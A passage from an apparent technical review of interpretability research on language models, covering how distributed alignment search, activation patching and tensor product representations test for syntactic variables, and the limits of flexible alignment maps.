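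The model learned different parts of this route at different times. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, swaps worked mainly at the first word and the last verb. By step 2,000 they also worked at "has", and by step 3,000 at "that". In a filler-gap task with a long distance between "who" and its gap, swaps worked at "who", the next word and the last word by step 2,000, but at the main verb only after step 10,000. Arora and colleagues conclude that models learn these mechanisms in discrete stages.

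The evidence for sudden change is limited because it comes from comparing only a few saved versions of the model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* patched whole states in the same model and found that the effects for filler-gap dependencies grew steadily. The effect for embedded questions was near its final level by step 4,000, while the effect for the much rarer pseudo-clefts was still below its final level at step 10,000. Both descriptions could be right if a new position joins the route quickly and its influence then grows. Small early effects from DAS also call for caution, because DAS found small effects even in the untrained model.

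### Why transfer is stronger evidence

Suppose a researcher learns a direction from pairs such as "I know who the man liked", which can end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him". If the direction also works on new pairs of this kind, it could encode an expected gap, the word "who", or a preference for a full stop. DAS tunes one parameter for each unit in the hidden state, and here it has fitted them all to this contrast.

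The researcher can then freeze the direction and use it to swap between "It was the boy that the man liked" and "It was clear that the man liked". The swap works only if these new sentences also differ along that direction and later layers respond to the difference in the same way. A variable for "gap expected", shared by both constructions, would explain a successful swap, whereas a quirk of the training sentences would explain it only if the new sentences happened to have the same quirk. Transfer is also more informative than the overlap between sets of agreement units, since two constructions could use the same units differently.

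Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, ran this test on seven constructions, counting embedded questions after "know" and "wonder" separately. They also counted the constructions in 16,622 annotated sentences from the web:

| Construction | Example | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | 504 |
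| Embedded question | I know who the man liked | 308 |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | 82 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was…) | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | 6 |

They trained one-dimensional DAS on Pythia 1.4B, using either one construction or all but one, and repeated this on two larger Pythia models. Transfer was significantly stronger to filler-gap constructions outside the training set than to two controls at every position in single-clause sentences. One control was subject-verb agreement over a similar distance. The other used verbs such as "ran" and "liked", where the expected next tokens are the same (a full stop or "him") but there is no gap.

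At the verb, the fitted regression implies a score about 4.3 higher when the displaced phrases in the training and test sentences matched in animacy. Including the test construction in the training set added only about 0.5, which was not significant. Standard accounts of filler-gap dependencies give animacy no such role, but changing animacy also changes the words, from "who" to "what", "liked" to "built" and "him" to "it". Boguraev and colleagues compare the result to the "lexical boost" in psycholinguistics, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily when its words are repeated. The direction they learned therefore seems to combine general information about gaps with information about particular words.

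### Sources and sinks

Transfer between constructions was asymmetric. To describe this asymmetry, Boguraev and colleagues drew a network with an arrow from each construction to every other, weighted by how well directions learned on the first worked on the second. They removed arrows with weights below a threshold, counted those leaving and entering each construction, and repeated this over a range of thresholds. A "source" has many strong outgoing arrows, and a "sink" has many strong incoming ones.

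Frequent constructions tended to receive less transfer and, more weakly, to give more. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model sees frequent constructions often enough to develop robust mechanisms for them, and reuses those mechanisms to process similar but rarer constructions. However, topicalization is rare but receives little transfer, and relative clauses are the most frequent construction but give little. The researchers suggest that these are exceptions because both are grammatically unusual. A regression supports the role of similarity, since constructions transferred better when, for example, they were embedded under the same kind of phrase.

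The trend in frequency is based on very few constructions. A construction could also become a sink for a simpler reason. Each arrow's weight is a share of the score on the *training* construction, so a construction whose next word is easy to change would receive strong arrows from all the others, whether or not the model reuses their mechanisms to process it.

Directions learned on single clauses transferred poorly to longer sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked on the first words, which are the same in both kinds of sentence, lost most of their effect at "said", and recovered by the final verb. If the model had kept one variable active until it reached the gap, the directions should have worked throughout.

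### Models trained on a child's amount of text

Pythia learned from far more text than any child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the transfer test on a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained on the BabyLM corpus. This contains about 100 million words, including child-directed speech and subtitles, and approximates what an English speaker has heard by about age 12. They compared direct questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalization, which is almost absent from it. After 100 million tokens, the scores were:

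| Direction learned on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Most of the effect transferred in both directions, so sharing between constructions doesn't require a web-sized corpus. Transfer was stronger from the rare construction to the common one, the opposite of what Desai and Nair had predicted from frequency. It is unclear whether this difference lasts, because the paper's text says it disappears with further training, but a figure caption in the appendix says it persists and grows slightly.

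At 10 million tokens, the equivalent of the input of a child between two and five, the scores were only about 3, whereas children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at around 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that models of language acquisition need built-in biases specific to language. The delay is good evidence that this network learns more slowly than children do, but it does not show what causes the difference. The model received only text, and a different architecture or training method might also remove the delay.

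### Shared words and shared outputs

Transfer between constructions could have a less interesting explanation. The direction might respond to words that both sets of sentences contain, or it might directly promote an output token that both share, such as the full stop.

The "ran" and "liked" control tests the second explanation only at the verb. At earlier positions its sentences differ in irrelevant ways, such as "Last night" against "Yesterday", so a swap there should have no effect even if the direction does promote full stops. If the direction at the verb only recorded that a full stop comes next, it should have worked on "ran" and "liked", but it transferred significantly less to them than to the filler-gap constructions. Desai and Nair had no such control, and they acknowledge that punctuation may have affected their results.

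Shared input words are harder to rule out, because the constructions in both studies use the same nouns and verbs. *Fine-Grained Analysis* tested DAS on sentences with entirely different vocabulary and a new template, and used several output words per construction. DAS directions trained on the original vocabulary did not generalise to these sentences, even for embedded questions alone. The paper therefore argues that DAS had fitted particular words, and that Boguraev and colleagues had not tested for this strictly enough.

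Evidence for a shared mechanism still came from activation patching, which requires no training and gave consistent results on the old and new vocabulary. In Pythia 1B, the same few attention heads, especially two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried the information to the verb in all seven filler-gap constructions. For negative polarity items, however, the paper found that the important components differed from one construction to another.

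Amplifying the output of those three heads improved or maintained accuracy on most of BLiMP's filler-gap sets, including gap types the researchers had not used to find them. It also helped with subject-verb agreement when a phrase or clause came between the subject and verb, so the heads may track distant dependencies more generally. However, a patch replaces a head's entire output, so the evidence is stronger for a shared route than for a shared variable.

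In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) changed the words more drastically by testing each direction in other languages. They covered 15 languages, four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, and three phenomena: number agreement, pronoun gender and filler-gap dependencies. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than transfer to other phenomena or to arbitrary outputs. For number agreement and filler-gap dependencies, transfer between languages also largely persisted with new grammatical output words, which is evidence that it doesn't depend on particular output tokens.

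But the test sentences were close translations of one another, so a direction for number agreement, for example, might carry the shared meaning of "men" and "uomini" rather than a grammatical feature. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues argue against this by citing the new output words and the finding that transfer weakens as the syntax of two languages becomes less similar. The second argument seems weaker, since languages with similar syntax, such as Italian and Spanish, also tend to have similar vocabulary, and the regression did not control for vocabulary similarity.

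Boguraev and Mahowald's *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) tested whether transfer varies as grammar predicts. English speakers readily accept "I know what she looked down and saw", but not "I know what he hates art and loves". Across 33 such verb phrases and 25 models, how strongly the models predicted a gap correlated with human ratings, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. In three of the models, they learned directions from simple embedded questions and applied them to these phrases. The swaps worked better where the model predicted a gap more strongly.

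They conclude that the usual filler-gap mechanism operates in these sentences and is blocked to varying degrees. However, the correlation results partly from the method. If a model assigns a gap little probability in the source sentence, there is little to transfer, so even copying the whole state would have a small effect.

### Choosing a pronoun

The same methods can distinguish between several explanations of one behaviour. In one test, the text first refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". The model must then complete "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair", where the correct word is "they". A model that copied the latest pronoun would produce "she", and one that followed a stereotype about technicians would produce "he". People make almost no errors on this task, but Gautam and colleagues found in 2024 that a single distracting sentence lowered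 models' accuracy by 34%.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for all three strategies, which they call group binding, recency and stereotype. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they found a subspace for each strategy, with best IIAs between 0.60 and 1.00. To check that the subspaces were distinct, they tested each on three datasets, one designed to isolate each strategy.

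Recency was clearly separate. In Gemma 2 9B, its subspace scored 0.99 on the recency data and 0.00 on the stereotype data, while the stereotype subspace scored 0.14 on the recency data and 0.70 on the stereotype data. Group binding and stereotype overlapped. The group-binding subspace was not the best of the three in any model on the data meant to isolate group binding, so the evidence for a separate mechanism that gives the right answer is weak. The depth of the subspaces doesn't establish whether the mechanisms are separate either, because the paper gives three conflicting sets of layers for one of the models.

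Trinley and colleagues also fitted a formula that combines the three strategies to predict the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" in ten models. They write that it explains 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, but these figures measure the similarity between probability distributions (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence), not the share of correct predictions. If a model gives the three pronouns probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% and the formula predicts 40%, 50% and 10%, the similarity is about 0.99 even though the most likely pronoun differs. Group binding alone scored at least 0.86 in nine of the ten models. The formula also used patches of whole hidden states, so its fit does not test the subspaces that DAS found.

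Ablating attention heads gave more direct evidence. In the smallest model, zeroing 11 heads that seemed to retrieve the pronoun linked to the occupation lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, while zeroing 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Qwen2.5 7B, disabling a single head that copied surface pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, which suggests that copying competes with retrieval. Each figure comes from only 50 test examples, and in Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the apparent retrieval heads lowered accuracy no more than zeroing random heads did.

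### Binding entities to their attributes

To choose the right pronoun, a model must track which attribute belongs to which person. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this problem using short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model marks each name and its country with a matching label, or binding ID, and answers by finding the country whose label matches the name.

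In their account, the label is a vector added to the representation of the word. For name e and country a in pair k,

state of the name = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

state of the country = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Averaging over many texts removes the particular names and countries, so the average state of the second country minus that of the first estimates b_A(1) − b_A(0), with the pairs numbered from 0. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's exchanges their labels. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging the names' labels instead should have the same result, and exchanging both should restore the original answers. Feng and Steinhardt confirmed all three predictions in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters:

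| Labels exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The last row is the most convincing, because two edits that worked by damaging the model would not normally cancel out. Changing the encoded positions of the words also made little difference, so the labels are not simply the words' places in the text.

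Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the labels transfer between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, they removed the labels, which reduced accuracy to chance (33%), and inserted labels estimated from the same task or a different one. Labels from the same task raised accuracy to 88%, those from a task about fruit to 80%, those from a task about coloured shapes to 71%, and those from short biographies to only 47%. Shared words and shared outputs are unlikely to explain the transfer from shapes, since colours and shapes have little in common with people and capital cities. Feng and Steinhardt also calculated the labels from averages, without training them to produce any output, which avoided the overfitting that affects DAS.

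In one question-answering task, Feng and Steinhardt found that the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding. Their main tests had only two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested longer lists in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that retrieval by an item's position works well at the beginning and end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle. Li and colleagues' groups of inputs showed the same weakness in Gemma 2. The models compensate with a lexical mechanism, which finds the answer through the word bound to it, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the answer.

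## How flexible the map between network and algorithm may be, from 2025

DAS uses only rotations to translate hidden states into an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function as the alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, so even a perfect IIA under such a map is not evidence of how the network works.

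### A map that fits any algorithm

Two algorithms can both always choose correctly between "is" and "are" but respond differently to a swap. One stores the subject's number and picks the verb to match. The other stores whether the subject and the nearest noun have the same number, in a variable SAME, then uses the nearest noun's number, reversing it if SAME is false. If the base is "The keys to the cabinet" and the source is "The dogs near the cars", the first algorithm takes "plural" from the source and still gives "are". The second takes "same" and, because "cabinet" is singular, gives "is".

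According to the theorem, one map makes the network answer "are" after this swap, and another map makes the same network answer "is". The proof needs five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one, as with all finite texts.
- Different inputs have different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state from which the later layers produce it.
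- The network is large enough to give each variable its own unit, in the right order, with a spare unit in every layer.
- The network solves the task on all ordinary inputs.

The map works like a codebook. Suppose it turns each hidden state into two code numbers, one for the variable and one for everything else:

1. Give each ordinary input a code in which either number alone identifies the input. The sentence about keys might get (17, 17) and the one about dogs (42, 42). There are always enough real numbers, because the inputs are countable.
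2. Swap the variable. Taking its number from the sentence about dogs gives (42, 17). No ordinary input has this code, so it does not yet stand for any hidden state.
3. Work out the algorithm's answer. The mixed code identifies both sentences, so it contains enough information to do this. With SAME as the variable, the answer is "is".
4. Find an unused hidden state from which the later layers produce "is", and let (42, 17) stand for it. One is always available, because each output has uncountably many such states and there are only countably many codes.
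5. Do the same for every other mixed code, and then for any variables in later layers.

Every swap now gives the predicted answer. To fit the subject-number algorithm instead, one would let (42, 17) stand for a state that leads to "are". The network need not have computed either variable, because the codebook already contains the results. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but it does not show that the map can be learned from a limited number of examples.

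### Flexible maps in trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested what researchers can learn in practice by comparing rotations with non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks. Adding layers or units makes the non-linear maps more complex.

One task was to complete sentences like the earlier ones about Mary and John. The algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then picks the other person. Guessing between the two scores 50%. In randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100%. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of its training. As training continued, maps with only one or two layers also became perfect. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

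The theorem does not cover untrained models, because they do not solve the task, but its proof suggests why the maps still worked for them. With a single variable, the mixed codes can stand for any suitable states, whatever the network does on ordinary inputs. The map can therefore make swaps between different inputs succeed even when the network gets those inputs wrong.

Another test used the earlier task of deciding whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer of a small trained network, which seemed to show where the network kept the "same or different" variables. With non-linear maps, IIA was almost perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network, the most complex map scored over 80% in the best of five runs.

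The most informative experiment used networks with a known algorithm. If p, q and r are three comparisons, "(p and q) or (q and r)" always has the same answer as "q and (p or r)". The researchers trained one network to store "p and q" and "q and r" in its second layer. Rotations fitted this algorithm perfectly and the alternative, "q and (p or r)", only about 75% of the time, but more flexible, non-linear maps removed almost all of the difference. The result was similar for a network trained on the alternative.

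Non-linear maps did not always succeed. In the task with pairs of objects, their accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. A map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but 1.28 million swaps with at most 55% accuracy. The hidden states were all distinct, so the map probably lacked the capacity for such a large codebook.

### The linear representation hypothesis

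Restricting the map to rotations rules out the codebook, but a rotation could miss variables that the network does not store in linear subspaces. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store their variables in such subspaces. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak one, which covers only some. They argue that the weak version is hard to refute, and that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

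There is good evidence that networks represent many individual features as directions. Studies have found directions for gender, plurality and the relation between a country and its capital in the last layer of a Llama 2 model, though not for the relation between a part and a whole. Other studies found directions for sentiment and truthfulness. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this is because networks multiply their states by matrices so often that information stored along directions is easy to process without distortion. The mathematical arguments reviewed by Lee and colleagues apply only to the last layer, where a single matrix multiplication turns the state into scores for words, so they do not establish that the middle layers, where most studies of syntax intervene, are linear.

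The strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. But not every reported exception is a problem for DAS. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent. A circle lies in a plane, though, and DAS can swap a plane by using two dimensions.

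The "onion" representations that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks in 2024 are a problem for linear maps. These networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. A similar problem arises in a hypothetical state with one number, s + 0.1 × o, where s is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and o does the same for the object. The four possible values are 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1. Later layers could recover both properties, but a linear map can only swap the whole number. If the base is 1.1 (both plural) and the source is −1.1 (both singular), changing only the subject should give −0.9, but a linear swap gives −1.1 and changes the object too.

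It is unclear how often this happens in language models. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. For syntax, Sutter and colleagues cite a 2021 study by White and colleagues, in which a non-linear structural probe outperformed the linear one with the same number of parameters. This result is evidence about what a probe can read, but it doesn't show what the model uses.

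A representation can also appear nonlinear because researchers chose a poor variable. Linear probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello distinguished black from white pieces with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. If a linear search fails, researchers may therefore do better to reconsider the linguistic property than to make the map more flexible.

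Sutter and colleagues call the choice between restricted and unrestricted maps the non-linear representation dilemma, and compare it to the dispute over probes. A linear probe can miss information that the model uses, while an unlimited probe can recover anything that distinguishes the inputs. Interventions can have the same problem, although they seemed to avoid it because they test the model's output. A learned map has to read the variable and determine how changing it affects the state, and a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm itself.

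### Linear maps that connect unrelated features

Even a linear map can produce a false result. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an absurd agreement rule, in which "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". Pythia 1B does not follow this rule, but a learned swap made the subject's gender control the verb's number.

For example, suppose the first number in a hidden state is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the second is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. Only the second affects the verb. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman" gives (1, −1). Let the map translate a state (g, n) into u = g and w = n − g, with u as the variable. For "The man", w is 0. Replacing this subject's u with the value from "The woman", which is 1, and translating back gives g = 1 and n = w + u = 1, so the verb becomes "are".

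This resembles the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the model normally uses the second number. The altered state, (1, 1), is the same one "The women" would produce. Checks for unnatural states or unusual activity in later layers could therefore miss the problem.

In this example, a rotation could raise n only to 0, because it cannot amplify the difference in gender. If g were −2 or 2, a rotation would be enough. In Pythia, rotations alone had some effect, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues got much stronger results by adding a general linear map on two of the rotated dimensions. They also proved that when one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, a linear map can always connect the two in this way. A rotation can do so only under stricter conditions.

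The model's ordinary answers contradict the gender rule. The other case is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might store whether the last digits produce a carry. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map found two dimensions where swapping the carry worked. For example, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Yet deleting those two dimensions lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after deleting random pairs. Manipulating them could therefore change the model's answer, but addition hardly depended on them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the deletion.

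### Several algorithms for one network

An algorithm may fit a network by accident even without a flexible map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to check every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two different algorithms each had an IIA of 100% in several places in this network, although the researchers aligned variables only with groups of units and used no learned map. They also found many subnetworks that reproduced the full network's answers, and several consistent interpretations of the same subnetwork.

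A network can store a variable more than once, so finding one algorithm in several places is not necessarily a conflict. Two different algorithms are harder to reconcile. However, the task has only four inputs, and so only 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Language allows far more varied tests, but they do not guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues discuss either accepting any explanation that supports prediction and control or requiring an explanation to meet several independent criteria.

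In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask, without first naming the algorithm, whether two networks work in the same way. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They create variants of each model by altering components that its task does not need, then test whether a variant's hidden states are closer, after the best linear transformation, to those of its own original or to those of the other model. The score is 0 if the original is closer every time and 1 if each is closer half the time.

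They first tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks with the same known algorithm had high scores. Different algorithms based on sorting averaged 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with algorithms based on counting. On sentences about people giving things to each other, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with one another and Pythia models scored 0.92, but the score between the two families was 0.13. This is consistent with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

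The results for syntax are less clear. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's prediction of the next word with its ability to name parts of speech. The score was 0.48 across all tokens, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-final punctuation, which they consider syntactic. Articles and prepositions scored no higher than average, as Sun and Toneva had expected, because they consider these tokens more dependent on meaning. Many linguists would call articles and prepositions grammatical words, so this pattern is weak evidence of a shared syntactic process. The method also has the same problems as earlier ones. It requires identifying which components are unimportant, although several subnetworks may fit the same behaviour, and its measure of similarity is linear.

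### Whether the replies answer the theorem

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, if any mapping is allowed, a physical system implements far too many computations. They still say that the network implements the algorithm, because the map gives complete control over the behaviour that the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training, and is more likely to do so if the algorithm's variables match the way the network works.

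The theorem covers all finite texts, so a perfect map exists even for sentences nobody has tested. Testing on new inputs still affects what researchers may conclude from a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because they cannot learn arbitrary mappings for sentences outside the training set. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed in the untrained Pythia model but remained perfect in the trained one.

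However, testing on new inputs of the same kind is not enough. In the tasks with comparisons, the test objects were new random vectors, but flexible maps still succeeded in untrained networks and fitted the wrong algorithm to trained ones. For agreement, a stricter test would use new nouns, constructions and output words.

If a map reaches 100% in a random, untrained network, the same score in a trained network is no evidence of what that network learned. An untrained baseline is therefore useful, but it does not address the theorem, which is about networks that solve the task. It also cannot distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network.

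Limiting the map's complexity excludes the codebook. It also has some empirical support, since simpler maps began to work as the Pythia model learned its task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Even a strict limit is not sufficient, because the map that made the gender rule work was only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

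Researchers could test a type of map more directly using networks with known algorithms. Before applying it to a language model, they could train a network to use one of two competing rules for agreement and check that the map identifies the right one. If the map fits both rules equally well, it cannot show which one the language model uses.

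## Replacing representations with explicit symbolic structures, 2019 to 2026

An alignment map translates hidden states into symbolic variables. Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, describing the input symbolically, for example with "cats" as the subject and "dogs" as the object, and computing from this description what the hidden state should be. They then replace the real hidden state with the computed vector. If the network still gives the right output, the description contains what the network needed from that state.

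### The binding problem

Replacing a network's representation with an explicit symbolic structure requires a rule for turning a structured description into a vector. The simplest rule is to add up one vector per word, but it ignores order. If "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) in either order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, whatever the vector for "chase" is. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a neural network can record which element occupies which position.

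Adding a label for each position does not help when everything is summed into one vector, because cats + subject + dogs + object is still the same for both sentences. (The binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found avoid this because each name and each country has its own hidden state.) A network could instead have separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would then need a vector for every word in every position, and nothing would connect the two vectors for "cats".

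Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, proposed multiplying instead. A tensor product representation divides a structure into fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are their positions. Every filler and every role has its own vector. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a matrix containing each number in f multiplied by each number in r. Suppose the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, and writing each matrix as two rows, we get:

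| Sentence | Subject ⊗ role | Object ⊗ role | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cats chase dogs | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (4, −2), (3, 1) |
| dogs chase cats | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

The sums now differ, and one can recover the words from them. To find the subject of the first sentence, one multiplies each row by (0.5, 0.5), a vector whose product with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0. The results are 2 − 1 = 1 and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and (1, 2) is the vector for "cats". This procedure, called unbinding, is exact if no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

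The numbers in a real hidden state would not line up with the entries of such a matrix, so the full formula adds a linear transformation W and a constant vector b:

h = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

W turns the entries of the matrix into a vector of the right length and can rotate and stretch the space. Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to build structure into a network. His longer account, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), raised the possibility that networks could learn such representations by themselves.

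### Fitting the formula to a network

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, presented at a conference in 2019, introduced a way to test this. The method is now called DISCOVER:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that gives each element of the input a role, such as its position from the left.
2. Run the trained network on many inputs and save its hidden states.
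3. Train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the saved states. The network itself does not change.
4. On new inputs, replace the network's hidden state with the formula's output and let the rest of the network finish. The share of correct outputs is the approximation accuracy.

Step 3 never uses the network's output, so, unlike DAS, it does not favor formulas that exploit a dormant route. The test is also stricter than probing, because the formula must supply everything the rest of the network needs.

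McCoy and colleagues first applied the method to small recurrent networks. An encoder compressed a list of up to six digits into one vector, and a decoder produced the output from that vector. These are the approximation accuracies for four tasks:

| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | Same role for all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the list | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
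| Reverse it | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort it | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The last column is a "bag of words", which records the digits but not their order. It works well only for sorting, where the original order is irrelevant, so these networks seem to encode order only when the task requires it. The formula can also fail, as no scheme gave a good fit to a network that read and wrote the list in both directions.

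The results for language were weaker. For four sentence encoders of the time, a bag of words worked nearly as well as any structured scheme on most tests. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training tasks, such as natural language inference, did little to make them encode sentence structure. They could not rule out that a role scheme they had not tried would work better.

### Learned roles and constituent surgery

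*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) removed the need to guess the role scheme. A second network assigned each input word one of 50 roles and learned these roles together with the rest of the formula.

The target was a recurrent network that translated SCAN commands into actions with 98.5% accuracy. For example, it translated "jump opposite left" into "turn left, turn left, jump". Learned roles gave an approximation accuracy of 95%, compared with 44% for the best hand-made scheme, in which a word's role consists of its two neighbours, and 4% for a scheme based on tree positions.

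The learned roles have numbers but no labels, so the researchers had to work out what each one meant. Role 30 occurred only with the word "and", and role 17 only in commands containing "after". Most of the others marked positions within a subcommand. The researchers wrote these patterns as an algorithm, which predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of new commands.

They also introduced constituent surgery, which edits one part of the structure. To change "opposite" to "around" in the network's encoding h, they computed

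h′ = h − W(f_opposite ⊗ r) + W(f_around ⊗ r)

and checked whether the decoder produced the actions for "jump around left". If the new word changed the roles of other words, they updated those too. The decoder usually gave the predicted output, even after several edits in a row.

The learned roles still provided no evidence of compositional structure in sentence encoders. Soulos and colleagues left out transformers because the method needed a single vector representing the whole input.

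### From lists to full stops

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, extended the method to transformers and large language models. They began with lists of up to six letters and three tasks: copying, reversing and alternating between the two ends. For each task, they trained ten copies of each of four kinds of network. One kind was a transformer whose decoder could see only the vector at the first position, so that vector had to hold the whole list. They fitted five role schemes to each of the 120 networks, making 600 fits. The scheme using both positions had an average accuracy of over 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other.

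For language models, they used the hidden state at the full stop as a single vector that might summarise the sentence. They tested seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, at five depths each. Because a language model does not have to reproduce a sentence from the hidden state at its full stop, they trained a new decoder to do so. The decoder was always right on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". On sentences with varied structures, it typically reproduced more than half of them without error.

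They then fitted the formula to these states and gave its output to the same decoder. For the varied sentences, they compared two schemes. One defined a word's role as its position counted from both ends, and the other as the path of dependency links from the word to the root of the tree. The scheme based on linear order was clearly better in every model. It remained better when they trained new decoders to output a syntax tree instead of the sentence, so the original decoder's task was not the reason. The result does not conflict with the success of the structural probe, because the states of individual words may contain syntactic information that the full stop's state does not.

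The decoder reproduced more sentences from the formula's vectors than from the real hidden states (96% versus 71% in the middle layer of GPT-OSS). McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model realises the symbolic structure imperfectly, and that the formula provides a cleaner version of it. They argue that the structure must be present in the real states in some sense, or the decoder would not have learned to rely on it. That seems right, but the formula computes its vector from the correct words and positions, so it can also restore details that are faint or missing in the model's own state. High approximation accuracy therefore does not measure how much of the sentence the state encodes.

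Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, measured how well a sum of separate filler-role pairs fits the hidden states for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The sum explained over 60% of the variation in the hidden states at the full stop in three language models, and over 90% in models designed to represent whole sentences. Only three words vary in these sentences, so those words determine the hidden state completely. Much of the unexplained variation in the language models must then come from combinations of words, which the sum leaves out, or from limits on the size and training of the fitted vectors.

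### GPT-OSS on six tasks

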